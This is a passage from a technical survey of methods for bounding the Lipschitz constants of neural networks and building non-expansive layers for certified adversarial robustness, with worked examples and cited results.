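Even the layer product requires the spectral norm of every layer, and the standard algorithm, power iteration, approaches that norm from below. Stopping early can therefore make the sensitivity bound too small. Power iteration starts from a random vector u of length 1. Each round computes v = Wu and rescales v to length 1, then computes Wᵀv and rescales it to get the new u. This strengthens the component that W stretches most. The estimate is ‖Wᵀv‖₂, the factor by which Wᵀ stretches v. It cannot exceed the spectral norm of W, because W and Wᵀ have the same spectral norm and neither can stretch a vector by more than that.

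Gram iteration approaches it from above. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, define W⁽¹⁾ = W and W⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ᵗ⁾ᵀW⁽ᵗ⁾. Each step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of W, it follows that

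‖W⁽ᵗ⁾‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)) = (σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t) ≥ σ₁.

The inequality holds at every step, so stopping at any step gives a valid bound. The smaller singular values quickly become negligible. With 1000 singular values, the bound at t = 10 exceeds σ₁ by less than 0.7% in the worst case, when all of them are equal.

A two-class linear classifier shows what the difference means for a certificate. Let the scores be y = Gx with

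G = [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]].

Its singular values are 2 and 1. At x = (1, 0) the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 2. The nearest point where the scores tie is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.7071. The certified radius computed with the correct norm is the same, 2/(√2 · 2). In the table, power iteration starts from u = (1, 0), and the first Gram entry is the Frobenius norm of G itself.

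| Step | Power iteration | Claimed radius | Gram iteration | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.844 | 0.7670 | 2.236 | 0.6325 |
| 2 | 1.988 | 0.7112 | 2.031 | 0.6965 |
| 3 | 1.999 | 0.7074 | 2.001 | 0.7068 |

Every radius from power iteration is too large. After the first step the radius is 0.767, but the perturbation (−0.53, 0.53), with length 0.75, moves the input to (0.47, 0.53), where the scores are 0.44 and 0.56 and the prediction is class 2. A bad starting vector increases the error. From u = (1, 1)/√2, which is perpendicular to the direction that G stretches most, exact power iteration returns 1 at every step, which doubles the radius. A random start will almost never be exactly perpendicular, but a nearly perpendicular one delays convergence, and the user cannot tell from the estimate how far it is below the true value.

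On 100 random matrices of size 2000 × 1000, Delattre and colleagues found that Gram iteration always converged to numerical precision in fewer than 15 steps, while power iteration often needed more than 2000 steps and sometimes 5000. Each Gram step takes more computation, because it multiplies two matrices where power iteration multiplies a matrix by a vector. The entries grow so quickly that the program must rescale the matrix at each step and undo the scaling at the end for the result to remain a bound. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the guarantee from the Frobenius norm to every matrix norm that satisfies ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖B‖.

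The matrix of a convolutional layer is too large to write out, but if the convolution wraps around at the image border, a Fourier transform splits the matrix for an n × n image into n² separate blocks. Each block has one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's norm is the largest of the blocks' norms, and Gram iteration can bound them all in parallel. Most networks pad the border with zeros instead. A wrapping convolution computes the same outputs when the image has a wide enough border of zeros, so the bound for the enlarged image also holds for the zero-padded layer.

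Small errors in the bounds for single layers matter because they multiply. For ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, Delattre and colleagues compared the products of layer bounds from several methods with a reference that used 100 rounds of power iteration per layer and zero padding. Gram iteration gave 1.92 times the reference in 0.26 seconds. Computing the singular values of every block gave the same ratio but took 725 seconds. An earlier method that relies on power iteration gave about 84,000 times the reference, and a fast closed-form bound gave nearly 3 × 10⁹⁶ times. The power-iteration method can also give a bound that is too low. For one layer of the smaller ResNet-18, it returned an upper bound of 2.03 when the reference value was 2.05.

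### Activations that are more than non-expansive

However accurately one computes the norms, their product ignores how the layers line up. Combettes and Pesquet recover part of this information from the activations. They call a function R α-averaged if

R = (1 − α) · Id + α · Q,

where Id is the identity, Q is non-expansive and α lies between 0 and 1. ReLU is ½-averaged, because max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z| and the absolute value is non-expansive. In effect, half of ReLU is linear, and two matrices with a linear map between them combine into one.

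For a network with one hidden layer, the change in the output splits into two halves. The linear half contributes at most ½‖W2W1‖ per unit of input change, and the other half at most ½‖W2‖ · ‖W1‖. Their sum is a Lipschitz constant. For the absolute value BA = 0, so the bound is ½(0 + 2) = 1, which is exact. With three layers, the same argument at both activations gives

¼ (‖W3W2W1‖ + ‖W3W2‖ · ‖W1‖ + ‖W3‖ · ‖W2W1‖ + ‖W3‖ · ‖W2‖ · ‖W1‖).

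On the random networks described above, this came to 0.67 times the layer product on average.

The gain depends on α. If an activation's smallest possible α is 1, it has no linear part for the bound to use, and the bound reduces to the layer product. This is true of the absolute value, and also of sorting, because sorting acts as a reflection wherever it swaps two components.

For m layers the formula has 2^(m−1) terms, so *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) describes the method's complexity as exponential in depth. But Combettes and Pesquet also give a recursion that computes the same value from only the m(m + 1)/2 norms of products of consecutive matrices.

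The computation needed for their tighter bound does grow exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. Between any two inputs, each ReLU passes on a fraction of the change it receives, from 0 to 1. The worst case occurs when every fraction is 0 or 1, so one can replace the activations with on/off switches and take the largest norm over all patterns of switches. On the random networks, this maximum averaged 0.45 times the layer product, but their 16 hidden neurons already have 65,536 patterns. Virmaux and Scaman's SeqLip searches these patterns greedily, but Fazlyab and colleagues warn that it may miss the worst one and return a value that is too small.

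### The small network in ℓ∞

These refinements don't improve the small network's ℓ2 bound, because the layer product is already 1, but they make a large difference in ℓ∞. At (2, 1), where the margin is 3, the ℓ∞ layer product of 1.96 per score certifies a radius of only 3/(2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.77.

Next, we fold the class difference into the last layer by subtracting the second row of W2 from the first, which gives y1 − y2 = −0.2h1 + 1.4h2. If each hidden value changes by at most t, this difference changes by at most (0.2 + 1.4)t = 1.6t. The first layer still has constant 1.4, so the product is 2.24 and the radius rises to 3/2.24 ≈ 1.34.

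The averaged bound also applies here, because the absolute value is non-expansive in ℓ∞. Without the ReLU, the folded network is the linear function x1 + x2, with constant 2. The average of 2 and 2.24 is 2.12, which gives a radius of about 1.42.

Finally, the two neurons have only four on/off patterns to check. The constant is 2 with both neurons on, 1.4 · 1.4 = 1.96 with only the second on, 0.2 · 1.4 = 0.28 with only the first on, and 0 with both off. The largest is 2, so the certified radius is 1.5, which is the true distance to the nearest tie.

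| Bound | Rate at which the lead can shrink | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product for each score | 3.92 | 0.77 |
| Class difference folded into the last layer | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Averaged bound on the folded network | 2.12 | 1.42 |
| Largest value over on/off patterns | 2 | 1.50 |

Folding costs almost nothing and recovers most of the loss, so it is worth doing before turning to a more expensive method.

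### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, captures the interaction between layers in ℓ2 without listing patterns. Consider one hidden layer. Let d be the change in the input, a = W1d the change just before the ReLUs, and b the change just after them. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so each b_i lies between 0 and a_i, and therefore b_i(a_i − b_i) ≥ 0. To prove that ‖W2b‖₂² ≤ ρ‖d‖₂², LipSDP searches for multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 such that

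ρ‖d‖₂² − ‖W2b‖₂² − 2 Σ λ_i b_i(a_i − b_i) ≥ 0 for all vectors d and b.

The sum is never negative for changes that the network can produce, so this inequality implies the claim, and √ρ is a Lipschitz constant. The left side is a quadratic form in d and b, so it is non-negative for all d and b exactly when a certain matrix is positive semidefinite. Minimizing ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

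For the absolute value, a = (d, −d). With ρ = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1, the left side simplifies to (d − b1 + b2)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant 1.

LipSDP does less well if the second layer is (1, −1) instead of (1, 1). The network then computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, whose constant is still 1, but LipSDP returns 2 because its constraints allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, which no input produces. For the same reason, neither LipSDP nor the bounds of Combettes and Pesquet can go below ‖W_m ⋯ W_1‖ for a ReLU network, as long as they allow every neuron the full range of slopes. The true constant can be smaller than this norm, as the example shows. Fazlyab and colleagues treat the norm as a lower bound on the true constant, and because their bounds for classifiers of handwritten digits came close to it, they concluded that the bounds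 were close to the true constants. Their results show only that LipSDP came close to the smallest value it could return.

LipSDP has three versions. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer saves time by using one per layer. LipSDP-Network, which the paper presents as the most accurate, also couples pairs of neurons, but the inequality it relies on fails for ReLU. Suppose the input to one neuron rises from 0 to 1 and the input to another from −2 to −1. Both inputs change by 1, while the outputs change by 1 and 0. The coupling constraint requires the difference between the output changes to lie between 0 and the difference between the input changes. Since the input changes are equal, the output changes would have to be equal too, but they differ by 1. A certificate should therefore use only LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer.

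For a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds on a nine-core processor. For 3000 neurons, it took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer took about 8. Deep networks are harder because the matrix covers all the layers at once, so Fazlyab and colleagues split them into sub-networks, bounded each one separately and multiplied the results. With five-layer sub-networks, computing the bound for a network of 500 layers and 50,000 hidden neurons took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer. Each split reintroduces the weakness of multiplying bounds layer by layer.

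*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but finds that it scales far worse than the layer product, despite several attempts to speed it up.

### Solving one layer at a time

The large matrix in LipSDP is mostly zeros, because each layer interacts only with its neighbors. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to replace the single large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy.

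Xu and Sivaranjani process the layers strictly in order. After layer i, their algorithm keeps a matrix M_i for which bᵀM_i b ≤ ‖d‖₂² whenever an input change d causes a change b in that layer's output. Geometrically, M_i describes an ellipsoid that contains every change an input perturbation of length 1 can cause. The algorithm starts with the identity matrix, which describes a ball. For ReLU, with Λ_i the diagonal matrix of the layer's multipliers, the update is

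M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_(i−1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i.

The Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_m M_(m−1)⁻¹ W_mᵀ, computed at the last layer. An ellipsoid shows which directions the earlier layers have stretched, while the layer product is only a single number.

For fixed multipliers, this sequence of small conditions is equivalent to the large one. But the algorithm chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, with a lookahead of only one layer, so the final bound can be looser than LipSDP's. Of the three variants, Acc solves a small semidefinite program per layer with one multiplier per neuron, Fast uses one multiplier per layer, and CF calculates that multiplier from a formula, without a solver. For the absolute value, Acc and Fast give 1, and CF gives √2 ≈ 1.41, which is still better than the layer product of 2. Solvers sometimes return multipliers that slightly violate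 the conditions, so Xu and Sivaranjani check each result and fall back on a simpler variant if it fails.

The running time grows linearly with depth. In tests on random ReLU networks with up to 25 layers and 60 neurons per layer, Acc was about as tight as LipSDP-Neuron, and CF was almost instantaneous. With 40 neurons per layer and a ten-minute limit, SeqLip produced no result even for five layers, and the method of Combettes and Pesquet failed from 20 layers on. A second set of tests used networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons and a one-hour limit. LipSDP could not finish on the whole networks, so Xu and Sivaranjani compared their method with LipSDP run on ten-layer pieces. Acc on one processor core took about as long as LipSDP-Neuron on three, and its bound was more than 10⁷ times tighter on one 40-layer network. This comparison favors Acc because Acc bounded the Lipschitz constant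 only on a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP bounded it everywhere.

### Local constants

A certificate at x requires a Lipschitz constant only for inputs near x. Many neurons cannot switch on or off within a small ball around x, and fixing their slopes rules out combinations of slopes that never occur there. For example, in the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the first neuron is always on and the second is always off on any interval around x = 3 that does not reach 0, so a local method finds the correct constant of 1, while global LipSDP gives 2.

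Xu and Sivaranjani build this into the layer-by-layer computation. Before choosing the multipliers for a layer, the algorithm uses M_(i−1) to bound how fast the input to each neuron can change. It multiplies this bound by the radius of the ball, then adds the result to the neuron's input at the center and subtracts it to get an interval of possible inputs. A ReLU has slope 1 if its interval is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. The intervals also narrow the range of slopes for smooth activations. These narrower ranges tighten the ellipsoid, which tightens the intervals at the next layer. Interval propagation, a form of abstract interpretation, computes similar ranges by a different method.

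The bound holds only inside the ball, so a local constant L(r) for the ball of radius r certifies the smaller of r and M/(√2 · L(r)), where M is the margin. This is why the small network's local certificate at (0, −2) was 1.2. The local rate of 0.2 would give a radius of 0.32/0.2 = 1.6, but that rate holds only up to r = 1.2. For any larger r, the second neuron can switch on, which raises the rate to √2 and lowers the certified radius to 0.23. It therefore helps to try several values of r and keep the best result.

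The gain from local bounds depends on the network. For the 30-layer network with layer product 3.07 × 10¹⁰, the bounds from Acc and Fast fell by many orders of magnitude as the ball shrank, and eventually approached 0.0015, the gradient norm at the center, below which no bound is valid. The improvement was more modest on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on large gradients, where the local bounds certified radii that were on average 6.14 times those from the layer product of 236. On large balls few neurons have fixed slopes, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a global method in that case because it takes less computation.

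### Choosing a method

Certifying radius ε in ℓ2 at an input with margin M requires a Lipschitz bound L below M/(√2 · ε). With a margin of 3 and ε = 0.5, any bound below 4.24 is enough. Computing this target for typical inputs shows how loose the bound can be. If the product of the layer bounds already meets the target, there is no need to compute a tighter one.

If the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant does not meet the target, a lower bound helps to decide whether a better method could. The gradient norm of a score, or of the difference between two scores, at any input is a lower bound on that function's constant. Luo and colleagues maximize this norm by gradient ascent to check known constants. If the largest norm found this way is already too large for the target, no global bound can meet it, though a local one might.

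The size of the network limits the choice:

- For a few dozen neurons, exact methods are feasible. Jordan and Dimakis compute the constant of a ReLU network with a mixed-integer program, and Zhou and colleagues use interval arithmetic that also accounts for rounding. Neither scales, but both can expose errors in faster methods.
- For one or two layers with up to a few thousand neurons, LipSDP-Neuron takes minutes and gives a global bound that covers every input.
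- For deeper fully connected networks, the layer-by-layer method is the better choice. Xu and Sivaranjani suggest starting with CF and moving to Fast or Acc if the bound is too loose. The time for the first layer gives an estimate of the total. A local bound requires a new computation for every input, whereas a global one is reusable.
- For large convolutional networks, the layer product with Gram iteration is often the only affordable option. Semidefinite methods treat a convolution as an ordinary layer, and one with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 image has more than 200,000 neurons.

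The way a network was trained affects the size of the bound as much as the method used to compute it does. Both Fazlyab and colleagues and Xu and Sivaranjani obtained smaller bounds for networks trained to be robust than for ordinary ones. If a large network has had no such training, every bound that is feasible to compute may be too loose, and the remaining option is to retrain it while limiting its sensitivity.

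## Building a network from non-expansive layers

If every layer of a network is non-expansive, the composition rule gives L = 1 before training starts, so there is no need to bound the trained network afterward. Layers with tiny weights satisfy this constraint, but they also shrink the margins until the certificates are useless. A good layer therefore shrinks distances as little as possible without enlarging any.

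In ℓ2 this leads to orthogonal matrices. Anil and colleagues considered single-output networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose gradient has length 1, the maximum the constraint allows, almost everywhere. They proved that one can replace every weight matrix in such a network with one whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. A square matrix of this kind is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for obtaining such matrices by whether the constraint acts in the loss, the layer or the optimizer.

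### A penalty in the loss

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add the following penalty to the training loss for every weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

The orthogonality penalty for a square matrix W is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. It takes only a few matrix multiplications to compute and works with any optimizer. But training also minimizes the classification loss, so the final weight matrices are only approximately orthogonal. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.02, the product of the norms is 1.49. A certificate for a Parseval network therefore still needs an upper bound on every layer's spectral norm, for example from Gram iteration.

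### Formulas that keep a layer non-expansive

A parameterization guarantees that a layer is non-expansive by computing its weight matrix from an unconstrained matrix θ, which the optimizer trains. The simplest method, spectral normalization, divides θ by its spectral norm. This sets only the largest singular value to 1, and Anil and colleagues found that the others rarely reach 1 in practice.

Björck iteration raises them all. It repeats the step

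W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the values are 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. For any σ between 0 and 2 the result lies between −1 and 1, so in exact arithmetic a single step makes any matrix with spectral norm up to 2 non-expansive. Further steps only bring it closer to orthogonal.

A gradient descent step on the Parseval penalty alone is identical to this step when β and the learning rate are both ½. In practice, Parseval training uses a much smaller β. At 0.0003, which Anil and colleagues cite as common, one step moves a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.5001. Anil and colleagues instead run two or three full Björck steps in every forward pass and 15 or more at the end of training. Three steps on a 1000 × 1000 matrix took about 0.06 seconds.

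The Cayley transform produces an orthogonal matrix without iterating. Let A = θ − θᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A, and define

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse exists because xᵀAx = 0 for every x. If (I + A)x were zero, then 0 = xᵀ(I + A)x = ‖x‖₂², so x itself would be zero. Transposing Q swaps the signs of A and the order of the factors, which gives

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

since I + A and I − A commute. The first layer of the small network is an example: A = [[0, 0.5], [−0.5, 0]] gives exactly W1 = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]].

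The matrix exponential of A is also orthogonal, because exp(A)ᵀ = exp(−A) is its inverse. Neither formula can produce W2, however, because both give only matrices with determinant 1, and W2 is a reflection with determinant −1. A block reflector can. It has the form

I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ,

where θ has fewer columns than rows, and it reverses every direction that the columns of θ span. The single column θ = (1, −2) gives W2.

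Other layers give up exact orthogonality to avoid inverses and iterations. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose ith entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. The almost-orthogonal layer, AOL, uses the weight matrix θD^(−1/2). The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, SLL, is a residual layer:

x ↦ x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b).

The bound for a general residual layer, 1 + L_φ, is too loose to show that the SLL layer is non-expansive. The SLL layer is non-expansive because it subtracts its second term and uses the same θ on both sides of the ReLU.

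Both claims follow because D − θᵀθ is positive semidefinite. It is symmetric, and in each row the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries sum to exactly the diagonal entry, which is enough to make it positive semidefinite. Therefore ‖θv‖₂² ≤ vᵀDv for every v. Setting v = D^(−1/2)u gives ‖θD^(−1/2)u‖₂ ≤ ‖u‖₂, which is the claim for AOL.

For SLL, take two inputs whose difference is d. Let a = θᵀd be the change before the ReLU and s the change after it. By the inequality that LipSDP uses, a_i s_i ≥ s_i² for every i. The squared distance between the two outputs is then

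‖d − 2θD⁻¹s‖₂² = ‖d‖₂² − 4aᵀD⁻¹s + 4‖θD⁻¹s‖₂² ≤ ‖d‖₂² − 4sᵀD⁻¹s + 4sᵀD⁻¹s = ‖d‖₂².

The same proof covers CPL, an older layer that uses the squared spectral norm of θ for every entry of D. AOL, CPL and SLL layers can start far from orthogonal, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites experiments in which they become nearly orthogonal during training.

### Steps along the orthogonal matrices

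All these formulas are part of the network, so training evaluates them in every forward pass and differentiates through them in every backward pass. This takes time, as well as memory for the intermediate matrices. The alternative is to start with an orthogonal W and use an optimizer whose updates keep it orthogonal.

An ordinary gradient step W − ηG, with G the gradient of the loss, would leave the set of orthogonal matrices. The optimizer therefore keeps only the part of the gradient that points along this set, S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), and updates

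W ← W · exp(−ηS).

Because Sᵀ = −S, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be too slow for a large network. Hu and colleagues observe that large models need small learning rates, so the exponent is small and a few terms of the power series are enough. They use two to four terms beyond the identity, depending on the Frobenius norm of the exponent, and compute the full exponential only if this norm reaches 1. An update then needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

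The shortened series is not exactly orthogonal, and the two-term version can expand distances slightly, which is unsafe for certification. For an exponent A with eigenvalues ±iλ, the singular values of I + A + ½A² are √(1 + λ⁴/4), so none is below 1. Hu and colleagues use this version only for norms up to 0.05, where the excess is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, but it can build up over a long training run. They therefore use a singular value decomposition to replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of every epoch. Every few steps, they also move W partway back to an earlier value, averaging the exponents because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. Without either measure, certified accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

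### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution applies one small kernel at every position of an image. Making the kernel orthogonal as a matrix does not make the convolution orthogonal, because the outputs at neighboring positions share inputs.

One solution again uses the Fourier transform to split a wrap-around convolution into one block per frequency, then applies the Cayley transform or a block reflector to each block. The equivalent ordinary kernel would be as large as the image, so even after training the layer has to transform its input, multiply at every frequency and transform back. These layers also need complex numbers. Hu and colleagues report that mainstream software supports them only at a precision that raises memory use and rules out the fast low-precision modes of modern chips.

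Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the terms of the matrix exponential's series to each input as repeated convolutions, with the drawback that there is no finished kernel to store. AOL and SLL extend to convolutions more easily, because the sums in D also run over kernel positions and the result is an ordinary small kernel.

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work at inference |
|---|---|---|
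| Parseval penalty | a few matrix products per update | none |
| Björck iteration | several matrix products per forward pass | none |
| Cayley transform | a matrix inverse per forward pass | none for dense layers, two Fourier transforms per convolution |
| Block reflector | the inverse of a smaller matrix per forward pass | none for dense layers, two Fourier transforms per convolution |
| SOC | a series of convolutions per layer | the same series for every input |
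| AOL | the product θᵀθ | none |
| SLL | the product θᵀθ | a second multiplication by θ |
| Steps along the orthogonal matrices | up to five matrix products per update | none |

The last method looks best in this table, but it handles only matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no update rule that acts on a convolution kernel directly and keeps the convolution non-expansive.

### LipNeXt: shifts in place of convolutions

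LipNeXt avoids the problem by having no convolutions. Its design is based on a theorem about convolution kernels that act on a single channel with wrap-around borders. Such a kernel preserves all ℓ2 distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. It then shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign.

This is because a kernel that preserves distances must have inner product zero with every shifted copy of itself. If a copy is shifted until its first nonzero entry meets the last nonzero entry of the original and no other nonzero entries overlap, the inner product is a product of two nonzero numbers. A kernel with more than one nonzero entry therefore cannot preserve distances. Hu and colleagues state the theorem for kernels of any size, but it can fail when the kernel is too large relative to the image. On a circle of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)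 preserves all distances, because a shifted copy wraps around and overlaps the original at both ends. The argument holds for a k × k kernel if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, which is 5 pixels for the usual 3 × 3 kernel.

A LipNeXt block first adds a learned position signal p to its input X, then computes

Y = Rᵀ · S(R(X + p)), Z = σ(MY + b),

where R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel. The shift S moves one sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left and equal shares to the right, up and down, while the rest stay in place. Without the shift R and Rᵀ would cancel, and pixels could not exchange information until the final pooling. In that case accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from 85% to 62%. Shifting every channel also reduced accuracy, perhaps because the network then loses track of where things were.

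The nonlinearity σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. At the end of the network, a pooling layer replaces each channel with its ℓ2 norm over all pixels. By the triangle inequality, each norm changes by at most the norm of the change in its channel. Squaring these bounds and summing over the channels shows that the pooling is non-expansive. Averaging over n pixels has Lipschitz constant 1/√n, so it would shrink the margins much more.

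These parts scale well. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. BRONet, which uses block reflectors in Fourier space, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

### Neurons that measure a distance

In ℓ∞, a linear layer is non-expansive if the absolute values in each row of its matrix sum to at most 1. Networks of such layers have given poor certificates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the linear map altogether. Each of their neurons computes

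u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the ℓ∞ distance from the input to a learned point w, plus a learned constant. The neuron is already nonlinear, so it needs no activation function.

A layer of such neurons is non-expansive. For any two inputs x and x′, the triangle inequality gives ‖x′ − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − w‖∞ + ‖x′ − x‖∞, and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged, so |u(x′) − u(x)| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖∞ for every neuron. The ℓ∞ norm of the change in the layer's output is the largest absolute change in any neuron's output, so it has the same bound.

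The last step fails for other norms. In a layer of m neurons that each compute an ℓ2 distance, a perturbation δ can change every output by ‖δ‖₂, which changes the output vector by √m · ‖δ‖₂ in ℓ2 norm.

Distance neurons are hard to train because the gradient of an ℓ∞ distance depends only on the component where x and w differ most. The remedy is to train with ℓp distances and raise p gradually, for example from 8 to 1000. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that a layer of ℓp-distance neurons with d inputs has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of up to d^(1/p). For six layers with 5120 inputs each, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is about 605 at p = 8 and still 1.05 at p = 1000. The certificate must include this factor unless the finished network uses true ℓ∞ distances.

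The same paper proves that two layers are enough to certify any well-separated training set. Each hidden neuron stores one training point and computes the distance to it. A second layer of distance neurons can turn these distances into one score per class, the negative of the distance to the nearest training point of that class. If points with different labels are always more than 2r apart, every training point has a margin above 2r and a certified radius of at least r. The construction memorizes the training set, so it does not ensure good predictions on new inputs.

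### What non-expansive networks can represent

A ReLU network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 cannot represent the absolute value, although that function is non-expansive. The gradient of |x| has length 1 everywhere except at zero. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, starting with length 1 at the output. No layer can lengthen it, so no layer may shorten it if it is to have length 1 at the input. But a ReLU sets the gradient to zero for every neuron with a negative input. Every neuron that affects the output must therefore have a positive input almost everywhere, so its ReLU passes that input through unchanged and the network is linear. Anil and colleagues proved this for all non-decreasing activations applied to each component separately.

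Requiring every layer to be non-expansive can reduce a network's margin. In the two-neuron network for |x| from the previous section, both matrices have spectral norm √2. Dividing each by √2 satisfies the constraint, but the network then computes |x|/2, which has half the margin. Larger networks can also fall short of the slope they are allowed. On a handwritten-digit task with a Lipschitz limit of 10, trained ReLU networks reached slopes of only about 8. Up to 10% of their neurons were positive on every input and so added no nonlinearity.

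GroupSort preserves a gradient's norm because sorting only reorders the gradient's components. The most common version, MaxMin, sorts pairs. It can compute |x| using two weight matrices with spectral norm 1. The column (1, −1)/√2 maps x to a pair, MaxMin sorts the pair in descending order to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the row (1, −1)/√2 maps that to |x|. Anil and colleagues also trained three-layer networks to fit a cone with slope 1 in 128 dimensions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, ReLU networks scored 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87, and networks that sorted the whole layer 1.00.

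Anil and colleagues proved that a family of non-expansive functions with one output, defined on a closed and bounded set, can approximate every such function if it meets two conditions. The family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and it must have a member that takes any two given values at any two given points, as long as the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. GroupSort suits the first condition because sorting the outputs of two networks placed side by side gives their maximum and minimum.

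The proof needs a mixed constraint, though, because in ℓ2 two first layers of spectral norm 1 that share an input can form a combined layer of norm √2. The theorem therefore limits the length of each row in the first matrix and the absolute row sums in all later ones. The case where every matrix has spectral norm 1 remained open. *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) proves that these networks can approximate every such function if the last layer may amplify by √2, which would divide the certified radius by √2.

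Other work changes the activation function instead. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) cites a proof that functions with three linear pieces are enough for one-dimensional inputs.

ReLU also works in residual layers. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with W of spectral norm at most 1 and τ between 0 and 2. With τ = 2, b = 0 and the single row W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer is exactly MaxMin, since it leaves (x1, x2) unchanged if x1 ≥ x2 and swaps the components otherwise. From such layers they build every non-expansive function that has one output and finitely many linear pieces, and these functions approximate all other non-expansive functions with one output.

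This result does not quite cover the networks that people train, which also limit the norm of the first linear map. The result leaves that map free and requires only that the whole network be non-expansive. Murari and colleagues therefore prove the same property for a second architecture, which has explicit limits on every matrix and needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs. For several outputs, their approximating networks are not guaranteed to be non-expansive. This does not affect a two-class classifier, which needs only one score, but whether the guarantee can be extended to more classes is an open question.

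### The limits of linear layers in ℓ∞

Preserving the gradient is not enough in ℓ∞. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) show this in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, using inputs whose components are each 0 or 1. Any two different inputs are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so for any labels, some non-expansive classifier has a certified radius of ½ at every input. However, they prove that networks of non-expansive linear layers and component-wise activations cannot achieve a certified radius above 1/(2d) on simple functions such as logical OR, where d is the number of components in each input.

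To prove this for OR, we compare the all-zeros input with each of the d inputs that contain a single 1, and add up the absolute changes in each neuron's value. In the first layer, this total is the sum of the absolute weights in one row, which is at most 1. A non-expansive activation cannot increase it. A neuron in the next layer combines these values using weights whose absolute values also sum to at most 1, so its total is at most 1 too. The same bound holds for every later layer, up to the two scores.

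OR has label 0 at the all-zeros input and label 1 at every other input. If the margin is at least M everywhere, the difference between the two scores must change by at least 2M in each of the d comparisons, or 2Md in total, but the two scores together can change by at most 2 in total. So M ≤ 1/d, and the certified radius M/2 is at most 1/(2d). With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a standard handwritten digit image, this bound is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5.

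The bound holds for every non-expansive activation applied to single components, even the absolute value, which preserves the gradient. These networks lack a way to compute a maximum. Zhang and colleagues prove that on inputs with d components between 0 and 1, the networks' worst error in approximating the largest component, or the kth largest for any k, is at least ½ − 1/(2d). For large d, this is close to ½, the worst error of the constant function ½.

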